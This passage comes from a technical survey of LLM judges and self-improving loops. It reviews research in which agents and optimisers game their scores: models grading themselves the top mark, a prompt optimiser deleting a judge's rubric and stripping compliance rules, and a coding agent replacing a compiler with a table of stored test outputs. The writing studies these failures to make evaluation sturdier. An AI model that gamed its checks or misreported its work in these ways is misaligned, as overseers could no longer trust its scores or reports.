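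Replacing the formal test with a language model that compares the two translations wouldn't remove this problem. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested six judges that check the inputs an agent gives to its tools. All six improved when they derived a reference value before seeing the agent's value, but the paper warns that this can lead them to reject other correct values. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge without the source material flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. The paper suggests that the question prompted the judge to form its own answer and compare the given answer against it.

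A match could also be wrong if the judge and the agent misread the source in the same way. This could happen with the zero-matrix error from the Riverside experiments. `A⁻¹` is the natural translation of "the inverse of A", so a judge writing its own version could easily make the same mistake, and the two false theorems would match. Zhou's guarantee for commit-first training also assumes that the judge's and the student's errors are largely independent.

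In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) describe a system that translates a rule into formal logic, translates the result back into English, and then translates that English into logic again. A solver checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. On 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, the English versions differed more from the original rules when this check failed than when it passed.

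But the second formal version depends on the first. If the Goldbach agent drops "greater than 2", an accurate back-translation reads "every even number is the sum of two primes". Formalizing that sentence reproduces the faulty statement, and the check passes. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions can match and both be wrong. Catching the missing condition requires comparing the back-translation with the original sentence.

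This suggests having a model commit to a reading of the code instead of a translation of the source. One model sees only the Lean code and describes it in English, and another compares that description with the source. The first model can't justify a missing condition, because it hasn't seen the source that includes it. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) uses this method and instructs the first model not to add or drop hypotheses. However, it also gives that model the theorem's name, which could reveal what the code is supposed to express.

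Mei and Douglas hide the comments in the code for the same reason. On their 471 statements about special functions, GPT-5.5 accepted 28 of 289 wrong translations when it judged them directly. Adding blind back-translation and the mechanical tests reduced this to 5, but raised the share of correct translations flagged from 18% to 45%. The results don't separate the effect of back-translation from that of the other tests. Unlike exact matching, though, back-translation works when a statement has many correct translations.

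### An opponent for the student

Commit-first judging is least useful when the judge is weaker than the student. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this situation in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems. The student could reason freely, so this test is less artificial than Zhou's.

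Without an opponent, the student's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The training still damaged the student, although the gap between reward and accuracy could not have grown as large as in Zhou's main runs because most answers were correct.

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which was the same model with a different prompt. The critic argued that the student's solution was wrong and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the official answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference.

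The critic can also hack the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this but left less room for careful arguments. In translation, a critic would have an easier job than the judge in one respect, because it can point to a specific missing condition that the judge can then look up in the source. Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics problems with definite answers.

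### When the model writes its own grade

The students in these experiments had to write an answer that a judge would accept. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) instead let the model set its own reward directly. Wireheading means interfering with the measurement of success rather than succeeding. The term comes from experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes and ignored natural rewards.

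Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions:

- **Control:** the model answered, and an external measure of quality set the reward.
- **Honest:** the model also graded its own answer, but the external measure still set the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's own grade was the reward.

The tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds over 100 examples.

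In Selfgrade, the model's best strategy is obvious: give itself the top grade every time. Suppose that the top grade is 1, that honest work earns at most r on average, with r below 1, and that future rewards are discounted by a factor γ. A model that always gives itself a 1 earns 1/(1 − γ) in total. A model that works honestly once and then gives itself a 1 forever earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). This is less by at least 1 − r, so working honestly even once lowers the model's total reward. The experiment was still needed because the calculation doesn't show that training will find this strategy.

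When Llama wrote summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while the quality of the summaries stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. The Selfgrade reward didn't depend on the summary, so writing a better one didn't raise the reward. Mistral, however, still reached 75% accuracy on arithmetic while inflating its grades.

Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average self-assigned grade minus the average quality. In the Selfgrade condition, inflation was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. When the grade no longer set the reward, inflation fell to about 0.55 for summaries and was near zero or negative for the other two tasks.

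The 0.92 overstates the effect of the reward. The difference between the two conditions, about 0.37, is a fairer estimate. Africa and Ting attribute the remaining 0.55 to overconfidence, but some of it may come from a mismatch between the scales. The external measure for summaries was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low. A model that grades a decent summary 0.75 when its ROUGE score is 0.20 would appear to inflate the grade by 0.55, even with no incentive to do so.

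Separating the grade from the reward therefore removed most of the inflation on tasks with clear answers. Africa and Ting caution that a more capable model might still inflate its grades if it realised that people use them for other decisions, such as whether to deploy it. Their experiment didn't test this, and it used models that were small even in 2025. A larger model might resist the incentive or exploit it more subtly.

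## Loops that rewrite prompts and programs to raise a score

Training can put a judge's mistakes into a model's weights, and a loop that rewrites an agent's prompt can preserve them in plain text that the agent will use on every later task. A typical loop runs the prompt on a set of test cases, scores the outputs, has a language model edit the prompt in response to the failures, and keeps the edit if the score doesn't drop.

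*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running such loops in production. The agents reviewed contracts, checked clauses against compliance policies and rated code quality. The paper is a field report, not a controlled experiment, and it lists eleven ways the score was misleading.

If the judge approves a bad line in a contract-reviewing agent's prompt, the mistake harms every later review. In a follow-up paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) points out that prompts have an advantage over weights here because people can read them, compare versions and restore an old one.

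You can't tell what an edit will do by reading it, though. One of Wahi's agents timed out on four cases because it kept trying to open files it had no access to. An instruction to skip the files fixed two of the cases. Nearly the same instruction, moved to the top of the section and marked as taking priority, fixed all four.

### Three edits that raised the score

Wahi's code-quality judge rated codebases from 1 to 5 on qualities such as robustness. A second model, the optimiser, rewrote the judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. In an early prototype, the following happened:

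1. The optimiser replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder.
2. The judge, with no rubric, wrote prose that contained none of the rating fields the software expected.
3. The software caught the error and filled in a 3 for every quality.
4. These 3s were closer to the experts' ratings than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92.
5. The loop promoted the prompt without a rubric as the best so far.

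For example, suppose experts rate three codebases 2, 3 and 4, and the judge rates them 4, 4 and 5. The judge is off by 1.33 points on average but still ranks the best codebase first. Rating every codebase 3 is off by only 0.67 points on average but doesn't distinguish between them. Nobody had thought of the default rating as part of the measurement, and the problem was found only through a human audit.

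The second failure came from the compliance work, in which an agent had to decide whether a clause broke a policy, quote the offending text and explain the problem. A judge compared the explanation with a human reviewer's but relied heavily on certain keywords. It once failed an agent that had correctly objected to a revenue target in a services agreement, because the explanation lacked the expected phrase. The optimiser responded by making the agent begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those keywords. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at identifying defects.

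Some of that rise may have been deserved, since the judge had been failing sound explanations over their wording. But the preamble appeared on every explanation, sound or not, so a pass became weaker evidence that the explanation was right.

In the third case, the labels were wrong. A program turned human reviewers' feedback into labels by looking for a particular string. If the string was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer had described a violation. One agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses was therefore labelled "compliant". The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the judge marked this as a false alarm. To fix this supposed error, the optimiser removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt. The agent had improved by the loop's measure, but it no longer had the rules it needed to catch the same omission in other contracts.

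A more accurate judge would have helped only with the preamble. The other two failures came from an error handler and a data pipeline. (Some agents also got perfect scores by reading stored answers.)

### Six rounds of fixing the judge

Wahi also tried to improve the code-quality judge, which was too lenient. For example, it gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that leaked memory until it crashed under sustained load. The human expert gave the service a 1. The table shows how often the judge's rating matched the reference rating after each change to its prompt.

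| Round | Change | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in backend code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar leak in interface code | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Rounds 2 to 5 changed the criteria in the judge's rubric and produced no measurable improvement. Round 6 changed only the order of the judge's output, putting its reasons before its score. In earlier rounds the judge had written the score first, so its reasons could not affect it. Wahi reports a gain of 9.3 percentage points, but this compares round 6 with round 5, the worst round. Compared with the original rubric, the gain is 5.6 points, or three codebases.

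Wahi's explanation for the plateau is that a judge can ignore or misapply a rubric, but can't write a score before its reasons if the format forbids it. One mistake fits this explanation. The judge noticed that a library's code silently discarded every error, and praised the code as defensive. Telling the judge to look more carefully would not have helped, because it had already seen the problem and misunderstood it. A more mundane explanation is also possible. Rounds 3 and 5 each added rules for one kind of leak, which can change the ratings only of codebases that have that leak.

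Other studies give mixed support to the change in round 6. *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) found that writing the analysis before the rating improved results on 85% of its metrics. *CLEV* (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy when a judge gave true-or-false verdicts on answers. Changing the content of a judge's prompt can sometimes help. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), adding labelled examples raised a judge's agreement with humans from 0.80 to 0.86, though on only 10 test samples.

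Tuning a judge on a few examples can also make it look more accurate than it is. One of Wahi's judge prompts matched the reference ratings on 80% of the 15 codebases used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of all 54. If the 15 are among the 54, the judge matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Engineers apparently rated the 15 and a model rated the other 39, so the difference in raters could explain part of the drop.

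### A veto the judge can't override

Wahi concludes that a judge should advise the loop but not have the last word. In the system that resulted, PROCTOR, one model diagnoses the agent's failures, another drafts a patch to its prompt, and a judge called the Teacher reviews the patch. Before the Teacher sees it, ordinary software checks that the patch:

- adds no more than one example
- makes no more than two edits to the instructions, or five if the diagnosis calls for restructuring
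- doesn't tell the agent to read files, search or run commands
- leaves a prompt that still parses and asks for the same output format.

Let M(p) be 1 if patch p passes all these checks and 0 otherwise, and let T(p) be 1 if the Teacher approves. PROCTOR applies the patch only if both are 1. It then reruns the training cases and keeps the patch only if

$$R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S)$$

where R is the pass rate, S is the old prompt and S ⊕ p is the patched one. A mechanical rejection therefore overrides the Teacher's approval, and the Teacher can't rescue a patch that fails the checks.

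The compile check plays the same role in the Lean loop by Lan Zhang and colleagues. Both kinds of check can reject malformed output but can't establish that the output has the right meaning. A compliance prompt still parses after losing its tax rules, just as draft 2 of Goldbach's conjecture compiled without "greater than 2".

Lean rejects only malformed code, whereas PROCTOR's limits on edits and examples can reject a good patch for being too large. The optimiser's instructions allowed four edits and three examples, more than the checks allowed, and Wahi traces two rejections to this mismatch.

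Wahi's rule would not have prevented all three failures. The format check would probably have stopped the rubric's deletion, as long as the deleted text specified the rating fields. But adding a preamble and removing a few rules are small edits that leave the output format intact, and both raised the pass rate because it came from the same faulty judge or labels. Testing on new cases wouldn't necessarily help because, as Wahi notes, the same judge can repeat its mistake on them.

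The remaining check, the Teacher, is also a language model and reads only the patch, not its results. Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversals in about 50 iterations. In six of them, the Teacher had approved a patch that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The 13 also include the deleted rubric, which Wahi says only a human caught. The optimiser gets up to three attempts at approval and retains the Teacher's earlier objections, so Wahi warns that it may learn to get patches approved without improving them.

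### How far to trust the field report

Wahi, the only author, built the system and can't release it, so nobody else can reproduce the numbers. All the models belong to one family, each pass rate comes from a single run, and most test suites have fewer than 20 cases. A model supplied 39 of the 54 code-quality labels, although engineers had calibrated it first.

Some of the percentages call for particular caution. No compliance suite has more than 19 cases, and no set that small can give both 23.1% and 80.0%, so Wahi must have pooled several suites or counted different cases before and after the edit. The best evidence that PROCTOR's improvements carry over to new cases comes from a suite of 100, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points, or only two cases, on the 19 held-out ones. The failures are more credible than the percentages because Wahi traces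 each one to a specific edit.

Other researchers have found prompts that game their tests. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, optimised 148 prompts containing instructions that software could check, such as a minimum number of sentences. In one prompt, TextGrad, an established method that edits prompts using a model's written criticism, changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". This makes a pass more likely but restricts the answer in a way the user never asked for. A language-model judge flagged such tricks in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of those from the paper's own method. It also flagged 12.8% of the prompts before optimisation, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute rates.

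Optimising against one judge can also raise scores from other judges. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) used a Llama model to guide its edits, and its prompts still outscored a rival method's when judges from other model families scored the same outputs.

### Gains that come from luck

A loop's score on a small test set can overstate its accuracy, even without a judge. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks that software can mark, such as sorting questions by type. Each round produced four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of cases. With 16 cases in that set, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out cases. With 256 cases, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

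Suppose four versions are all 70% accurate and make their errors independently. The luckiest of the four will score about 82% on average on 16 cases, and about 73% on 256 cases. The loop keeps that version and records its score as progress, even though the loop hasn't found any flaw in the marking.

GEPA, a popular prompt optimiser, had the same problem. With 16 cases, its apparent gain on sorting questions was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. On school mathematics, it had an apparent gain of 6.2 points for a program that was actually 0.9 points worse. Most of Wahi's suites are about this small, so some of the accepted patches may also have been accepted by chance.

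Stricter acceptance rules didn't reliably help. One rule required the winning version to beat the current one again on a second half of the cases, but loops that used it ended up no better on average. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused cases removed the average overstatement, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### Faster code that doesn't save time

Wahi's failures involved judges, labels and a parser. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a paper from a workshop at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, shows that agents can also raise a score without real improvement when the loop measures something concrete, such as the speed of a program. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprint the paper in *SpecBench* alongside a larger follow-up.

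The workshop study used two sets of tasks. In 43 tasks from Kernel-Bench, an agent rewrote a small program for a graphics chip to make it faster. The agent could see how fast the program ran in isolation, while the researchers privately measured whether it sped up the training of a whole model. In 10 problems from ALE-Bench, on topics such as scheduling and packing, the agent saw its score on a limited set of instances, while the researchers scored it on the full hidden set. Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude-Opus-4.5 each worked on every task for 100 steps, in five configurations with three trials per configuration.

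The study counts a run as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden one didn't. This happened in 73.8% of Kernel-Bench runs and 46.8% of ALE-Bench runs. Longer searches made reward hacking worse. On Kernel-Bench, the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100.

This definition includes honest work that made no practical difference. If an operation takes 1% of training time, doubling its speed saves only 0.5%, which could easily disappear in measurement noise. The 73.8% therefore measures how often the visible score was misleading, and the share of agents that exploited a loophole could be much lower.

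The researchers also had agents review their own runs for signs of reward hacking. The table shows the percentage of runs that counted as hacking.

| When the agent reviewed its run | Kernel-Bench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5 | 44.1 |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6 | 39.8 |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9 | 53.6 |
| After each improvement in the visible score | 59.1 | 64.8 |

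Some of these differences are probably noise, since it's hard to see why reviewing 15% of steps would help when 10% and 20% don't. Reviewing each improvement gave the best result on Kernel-Bench and the worst on ALE-Bench.

In the follow-up, Zhao and colleagues gave agents 30 larger programming jobs. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden ones checked whether the features worked together. One agent, asked to write a C compiler, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search selected the table because its visible score was higher.

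Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote features that worked separately but failed together. Adding visible tests for combinations of features cut the gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests from 35 points to 9 for a database, but widened it by 25 points for the C compiler.

Selecting on a hidden score may work better. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent's code. It kept a rewrite only if the new agent's solutions did better on data the agent never saw, and seven passed. On 38 separate tests with graphics-chip programs, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%. The rate was 39% for an agent that people had developed over two years.

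That is a drop from about 21 tests to 12 in a single run, and there was no comparison loop that selected on visible scores. The hidden score also may not have caused the drop in hacking, because the final agent's code added a reminder to every prompt that asked for code. The reminder said that private data would determine the score and that the model should prefer robust solutions.

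## When a higher judge score means a better output

Srikanth and colleagues could select using a score that their agent never saw. Most loops have only the judge's score, so it is important to know when a higher score means a better output.

Let R(x) be the true quality of an output x and S(x) the judge's score on the same scale. The judge's error is e(x) = S(x) − R(x), which is positive when the judge overrates the output. (Wang and colleagues subtract the other way round.) If a loop replaces x with y, then

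$$R(y)-R(x)=\big(S(y)-S(x)\big)-\big(e(y)-e(x)\big)$$

In words, the gain in quality is the gain in score minus the growth in the judge's error.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose a judge scores every translation one point too high. The error cancels when the judge compares two drafts, so the judge picks the same one a perfect judge would. But the error does harm if the loop stops at a fixed score. If that score is 9, the loop accepts translations that deserve an 8.

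An error that favours particular wrong outputs doesn't cancel. Wahi illustrates this with an invented task that has five possible outputs and two faulty judges:

| Output | Share of drafts | True quality | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

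A single draft has an average quality of 0.31. If judge A picks the draft it scores highest out of 8, average quality rises to 0.68. With 100 drafts, quality falls to 0.29, while judge A's average score climbs to 0.95. With 1,000 drafts, the score is almost 1 and quality is 0.10, because nearly every pick is output e.

Under judge B, quality drops to 0.18 with only two drafts and to almost zero with ten, because half of all drafts are the worthless output that B scores highest.

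In practice, judge A is more dangerous than judge B because its errors are harder to detect. Its score is within 0.1 of the true value for 96% of drafts, so it would do well in the usual test of agreement with humans. A test on ordinary drafts would immediately reveal judge B's errors.

Random error is a milder problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, considered a score equal to quality plus independent noise. If quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a draft that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point better than the average draft. The score overstates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better output on average. This no longer holds if the judge makes rare, very large errors, because the highest scores then come mostly from those errors.

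### Retrying until the judge accepts

If a judge has an independent 5% chance of passing each wrong draft, an agent that can't translate a statement correctly will get a wrong translation accepted 5% of the time with one draft and about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰) with up to ten.

Retrying looks much better on statements where every fresh draft has the same chance p of being right. With m as the judge's false acceptance rate and f as its false rejection rate, the share of accepted outputs that are right is

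$$\frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f)+(1-p)m}$$

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. If p is 70%, m is 5% and f is 10%, then 97.7% of accepted outputs are right, whether the judge accepted them on the first attempt or the tenth. Retrying only increases the number of statements that get an accepted translation.

A real collection contains both sorts of statement. Suppose that 80 out of 100 statements are like the second example and the agent can't translate the other 20:

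| Drafts allowed | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4 | 2.2 | 95.8% |
| 3 | 74.6 | 4.6 | 94.2% |
| 10 | 78.1 | 9.9 | 88.8% |

Raising the limit from one draft to three adds 24 right translations and about 2 wrong ones, while raising it from three to ten adds another 3.5 right and 5.3 wrong. By the fifth draft, an acceptance is about as likely to be wrong as right. On the tenth, it is wrong 99% of the time, because nearly all the statements still in the loop are ones the agent can't translate. A developer should therefore record how many attempts each accepted output took and be suspicious of the late ones.

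These numbers assume that the judge's errors are independent from draft to draft. Suppose instead that the judge accepts every wrong draft on 5% of statements and no wrong drafts on the rest. Its average false acceptance rate is still 5%, but it now accepts only about one wrong translation across the 20 untranslatable statements, however often the agent retries. On the translatable statements, retrying raises the share of accepted outputs that are right from 97.7% to 98.4%, because most of the accepted translations it adds come from statements where the judge accepts no wrong drafts.

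Judges' blind spots limit the damage from retrying, but they also make second opinions less useful. Every judge that Mei and Douglas compared accepted a vacuous theorem about Fresnel integrals, in which the code orders the zeros by real part instead of absolute value.

Consistently rejecting correct outputs is worse for a loop than consistently accepting wrong ones. If the judge rejects every correct translation of a statement, perhaps because the correct encoding looks odd, any translation it does accept will be wrong. This is a practical concern, since most of the mistaken rejections persisted when the Riverside researchers regraded rejected outputs five times.

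The judge's comments change the calculation again, because revised drafts aren't independent attempts. An agent that reads the judge's objections may learn to remove the errors the judge flagged and keep the ones it missed. If comments double the false acceptance rate to 10% after the first draft, the chance that the judge accepts a wrong translation of the untranslatable statement within ten drafts rises from 40% to 63%.

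For other statements, comments also make right drafts more likely. The odds that an accepted output is right are p(1 − f) to (1 − p)m. If comments raise p from 30% to 60% and f stays the same, p/(1 − p) grows by a factor of 3.5, so accepted outputs become more reliable unless m grows by at least that factor. I don't know of a translation experiment that measured how comments change both p and m.

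Some evidence suggests that revising works better than starting again only when the model is fairly capable. Lan Zhang and colleagues compared eight separate drafts with six rounds of repair based on Lean's error messages, letting GPT-4.1-mini pick the best version in each case. On miniF2F, DeepSeek-Prover scored 69% with separate drafts and 45% with repairs, while GPT-5.4 scored 45% with separate drafts and 52% with repairs. However, these scores are the judge's own.

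### When the rejected draft was right

As a translator improves, a growing share of the drafts that the judge rejects are faithful, as the formula for the Riverside judges showed. Revising the rejected drafts could then spoil many correct translations while fixing few errors.

Let v be the share of rejected drafts that are wrong. If revision repairs a fraction r of the wrong ones and breaks a fraction h of the right ones, it increases the number of right translations only if

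$$vr>(1-v)h$$

Zhang and colleagues tested LeanScorer on the human-labelled sample of Aristotle's translations. It rejected 14 outputs that compiled, but the human majority considered 11 of those faithful. A loop that revised all 14 could fix the three wrong translations but break four of the faithful ones, leaving fewer faithful translations than before. Zhang and colleagues' own pair of judges rejected only seven outputs that compiled, of which three were faithful.

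Revising the newer translators' output in response to GPT-5.2's verdicts has even less potential to improve it. Of the 54 translations GPT-5.2 rejected, 4 had translation errors and 32 were misjudged. Fixing all 4 errors would produce no net gain if revision also broke 4 of the 32 misjudged translations.

A judge's mistaken comment can do more damage than a mistaken grade. When Opus 5.5 corrected a false textbook statement by adding a missing hypothesis, GPT-5.2 sometimes rejected the correction. An agent that followed the judge's comment would delete the hypothesis and make the statement false again.

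Lan Zhang and colleagues keep the old version unless the new one scores strictly higher. This protects a correct translation only if the judge gave it a decent score. If the judge mistakenly gave it 2 out of 10, almost any revision would replace it. Grading a rejected draft again before revising it would catch some chance errors, but not a judge's consistent bias against an encoding.

A better rule is to revise only when something other than the judge can confirm the fault. Mei and Douglas ran their checks on 400 statements from the Riverside team and had experts review the flagged ones labeled "correct". The numerical check, which evaluates a formula at sample points, flagged 41 of these, and all had real defects. The language-model checks flagged 50, of which 25 were false alarms.

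Even a confirmed fault doesn't always call for a new translation, since most of those 41 defects were in the source. In one exercise, the claim is that the first m + 1 terms of the Taylor series of a function f at 0, divided by f(0), have a sum that differs from 1 by at most $C|z|^{m+1}$, with a single constant C for every m and every z in the unit disk. For f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1, the sum is 1 + z, which differs from 1 by |z|. C would therefore have to be at least 1/|z|, which grows without limit as z approaches 0, so the claim is false. The Lean code translates it faithfully, and every judge accepted the code. The loop should stop and ask a person in such a case, because revising the code until the numerical check passed would produce a true theorem that isn't in the source.

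When a translator is nearly always right, the sensible default is to keep the first draft that compiles and send any rejected draft to a person or a different kind of check. If nobody is available to review it, capping revisions at two or three limits the harm.

### How far best-of-n can move the output

Best-of-n is easier to analyse than revision because the drafts are independent. A common measure of how far it moves a model from its usual behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output that selection returns, take the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made it, and average the results. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that

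$$\mathrm{KL}\le\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 10, this is 2.30 − 0.90, or about 1.40 in natural-log units.

Earlier papers treated the formula as an equality. Beirami and colleagues disprove that with a model with two equally likely outputs. However many drafts the judge scores, selection can at most double the probability of the better-scoring output, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. The formula is nearly exact when the model has so many possible outputs that it rarely produces the same one twice.

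Selecting from ten drafts can make a given output up to ten times as likely. In Wahi's example, selection by judge A raises the share of output e from 0.5% to 4.9%. The bound is the same whether the favoured output is excellent or worthless, so it doesn't limit the loss of quality.

Wahi derives a limit on how much the judge's average error can grow. The limit is the width of the judge's range of errors times the square root of half the divergence. For judge A and ten drafts, this gives 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual growth is 0.14, so the limit holds but is too loose to be useful here.

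A method with lower divergence is also not necessarily less risky. In another of Wahi's examples, the judge overrates a policy with a divergence of 0.28 by 0.15, but overrates one with a divergence of only 0.013 by 0.40, because the second policy's small shift is towards the output that the judge overrates.

The bound also requires the ten drafts to be independent draws from one fixed model, so it doesn't cover loops where each draft depends on the last or where the agent's prompt changes between rounds.

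### Four ways the curve can go

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of this problem in 2022. A reward model with 6 billion parameters (a model trained to predict human preferences) stood in for the humans, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. As best-of-n or reinforcement learning pushed up a small model's score, the large model's score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the best-of-n results fitted

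$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the small reward model. This peaks at d = α/2β. The fit used data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held up to 60,000.

These models are now old, and the humans were simulated, but the rise and fall became the standard picture of reward hacking. It isn't the only possibility. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four. They rank a model's ordinary drafts by judge score and ask how true quality changes with the score at the bottom and top of the ranking:

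| Regime | At the bottom, a higher score means | At the top, a higher score means | As selection gets stronger, quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | no worse | no worse | keeps rising |
| Reward hacking | better | worse | rises, then falls |
| Reward "grokking" | worse | better | falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | no better | no better | keeps falling |

With very many drafts, nearly every pick comes from the top of the ranking, so quality there determines the result. The condition at the bottom is less useful in practice, because best-of-n starts from one ordinary draft, which is equally likely to come from anywhere in the ranking. Under Wahi's judge B, quality rises with the score over the lower half of the ranking and collapses at the top. This puts judge B in the second row, yet the quality of the picked draft falls from the second draft onwards.

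The average quality of best-of-n can change direction more than once as the number of drafts grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it can do so at most once for any bounded measure of quality. Suppose that quality is 0 for the lowest-scoring 30% of drafts, 0.5 for the next 40%, 0.1 for the next 28% and 1 for the top 2%. The average is then 0.25 with one draft, 0.29 with two, 0.25 with six and 0.88 with a hundred, so it rises, falls and rises again. Their claim does hold if quality itself changes direction at most once as the judge's score rises.

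Their remedy, HedgeTune, finds the peak in advance. The developer collects a sample of drafts with both judge scores and true quality, and HedgeTune calculates n, the number of drafts at which one more stops helping. In Wahi's example, it would choose 8 drafts for judge A and 1 for judge B.

HedgeTune can also tune two gentler methods:

- **Soft best-of-n** draws n drafts and picks one at random, with higher-scoring drafts more likely to win. A setting called λ controls how much the score matters, from not at all to ordinary best-of-n.
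- **Best-of-Poisson** draws a random number of drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one. It comes very close to the best possible tradeoff between score and divergence.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the score misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more drafts, a well-tuned soft best-of-n gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n.

A good calibration sample is hard to get. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge could supply the "true" scores, but then the tuning inherits that judge's blind spots. For a Lean translator, the sample would need expert labels, and a new model or prompt would require a new sample. The sample would also need enough drafts from the very top of the ranking, where labels are scarcest and matter most.

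How much search a reward model can stand also depends on how much it learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the allowed divergence. Once K passes about log M, further search has nothing to offer and risks hacking. More data helps, but very slowly: in this formula, doubling the gain takes the fourth power of the data.

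The experiments varied the amount of data, M, from 600 to 300,000 and used up to 8,192 drafts per prompt, again with a large reward model in place of humans. The square root of log M fitted the results very well, although plain log M did about equally well for the smallest reward models. The law doesn't transfer directly to a general-purpose model with a rubric, because there is no obvious value to use for M.

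### The earlier cases side by side

Researchers disagree about what counts as reward hacking. Pan and colleagues use the term when the judge's scores diverge significantly from human scores, while Khalaf and colleagues use it only when quality falls as the judge's score rises. The miniF2F results from Lan Zhang and colleagues' loop count as reward hacking under the first definition but not the second, because the human expert's scores rose about half as much as the judge's. The table therefore shows how quality changed, without classifying results as reward hacking.

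| Case | What changes | Who or what scores it | Shared context? | Independent check | Did quality rise with the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside agent | Lean statement | Compiler during the run, two judges afterwards | No | Human reviewers | Partly: just over half of the added compiling outputs passed the judges |
| Lan Zhang and colleagues' loop | Lean statement and proof | GPT-4.1-mini | Only its comments | One expert and a second judge | Yes, but by less than the score |
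| ATF | Drafts, and weights in training | Two Qwen-family judges | Only their explanations | Three experts, who saw the verdicts | Probably, most clearly in combinatorics |
| ReForm | Drafts, and weights in training | Itself, and two other judges in training | Yes, for its own critiques | Experts, on two benchmarks | Unknown: the experts graded nothing from before reinforcement learning |
| Essays, GPT-3.5 | Essay | A second copy of the author | Yes | Human graders | No, except for grammar |
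| Patent applications | Draft application | A separate judge | No, apart from its report | One attorney | Unknown: the attorney's grades don't show a trend by round |
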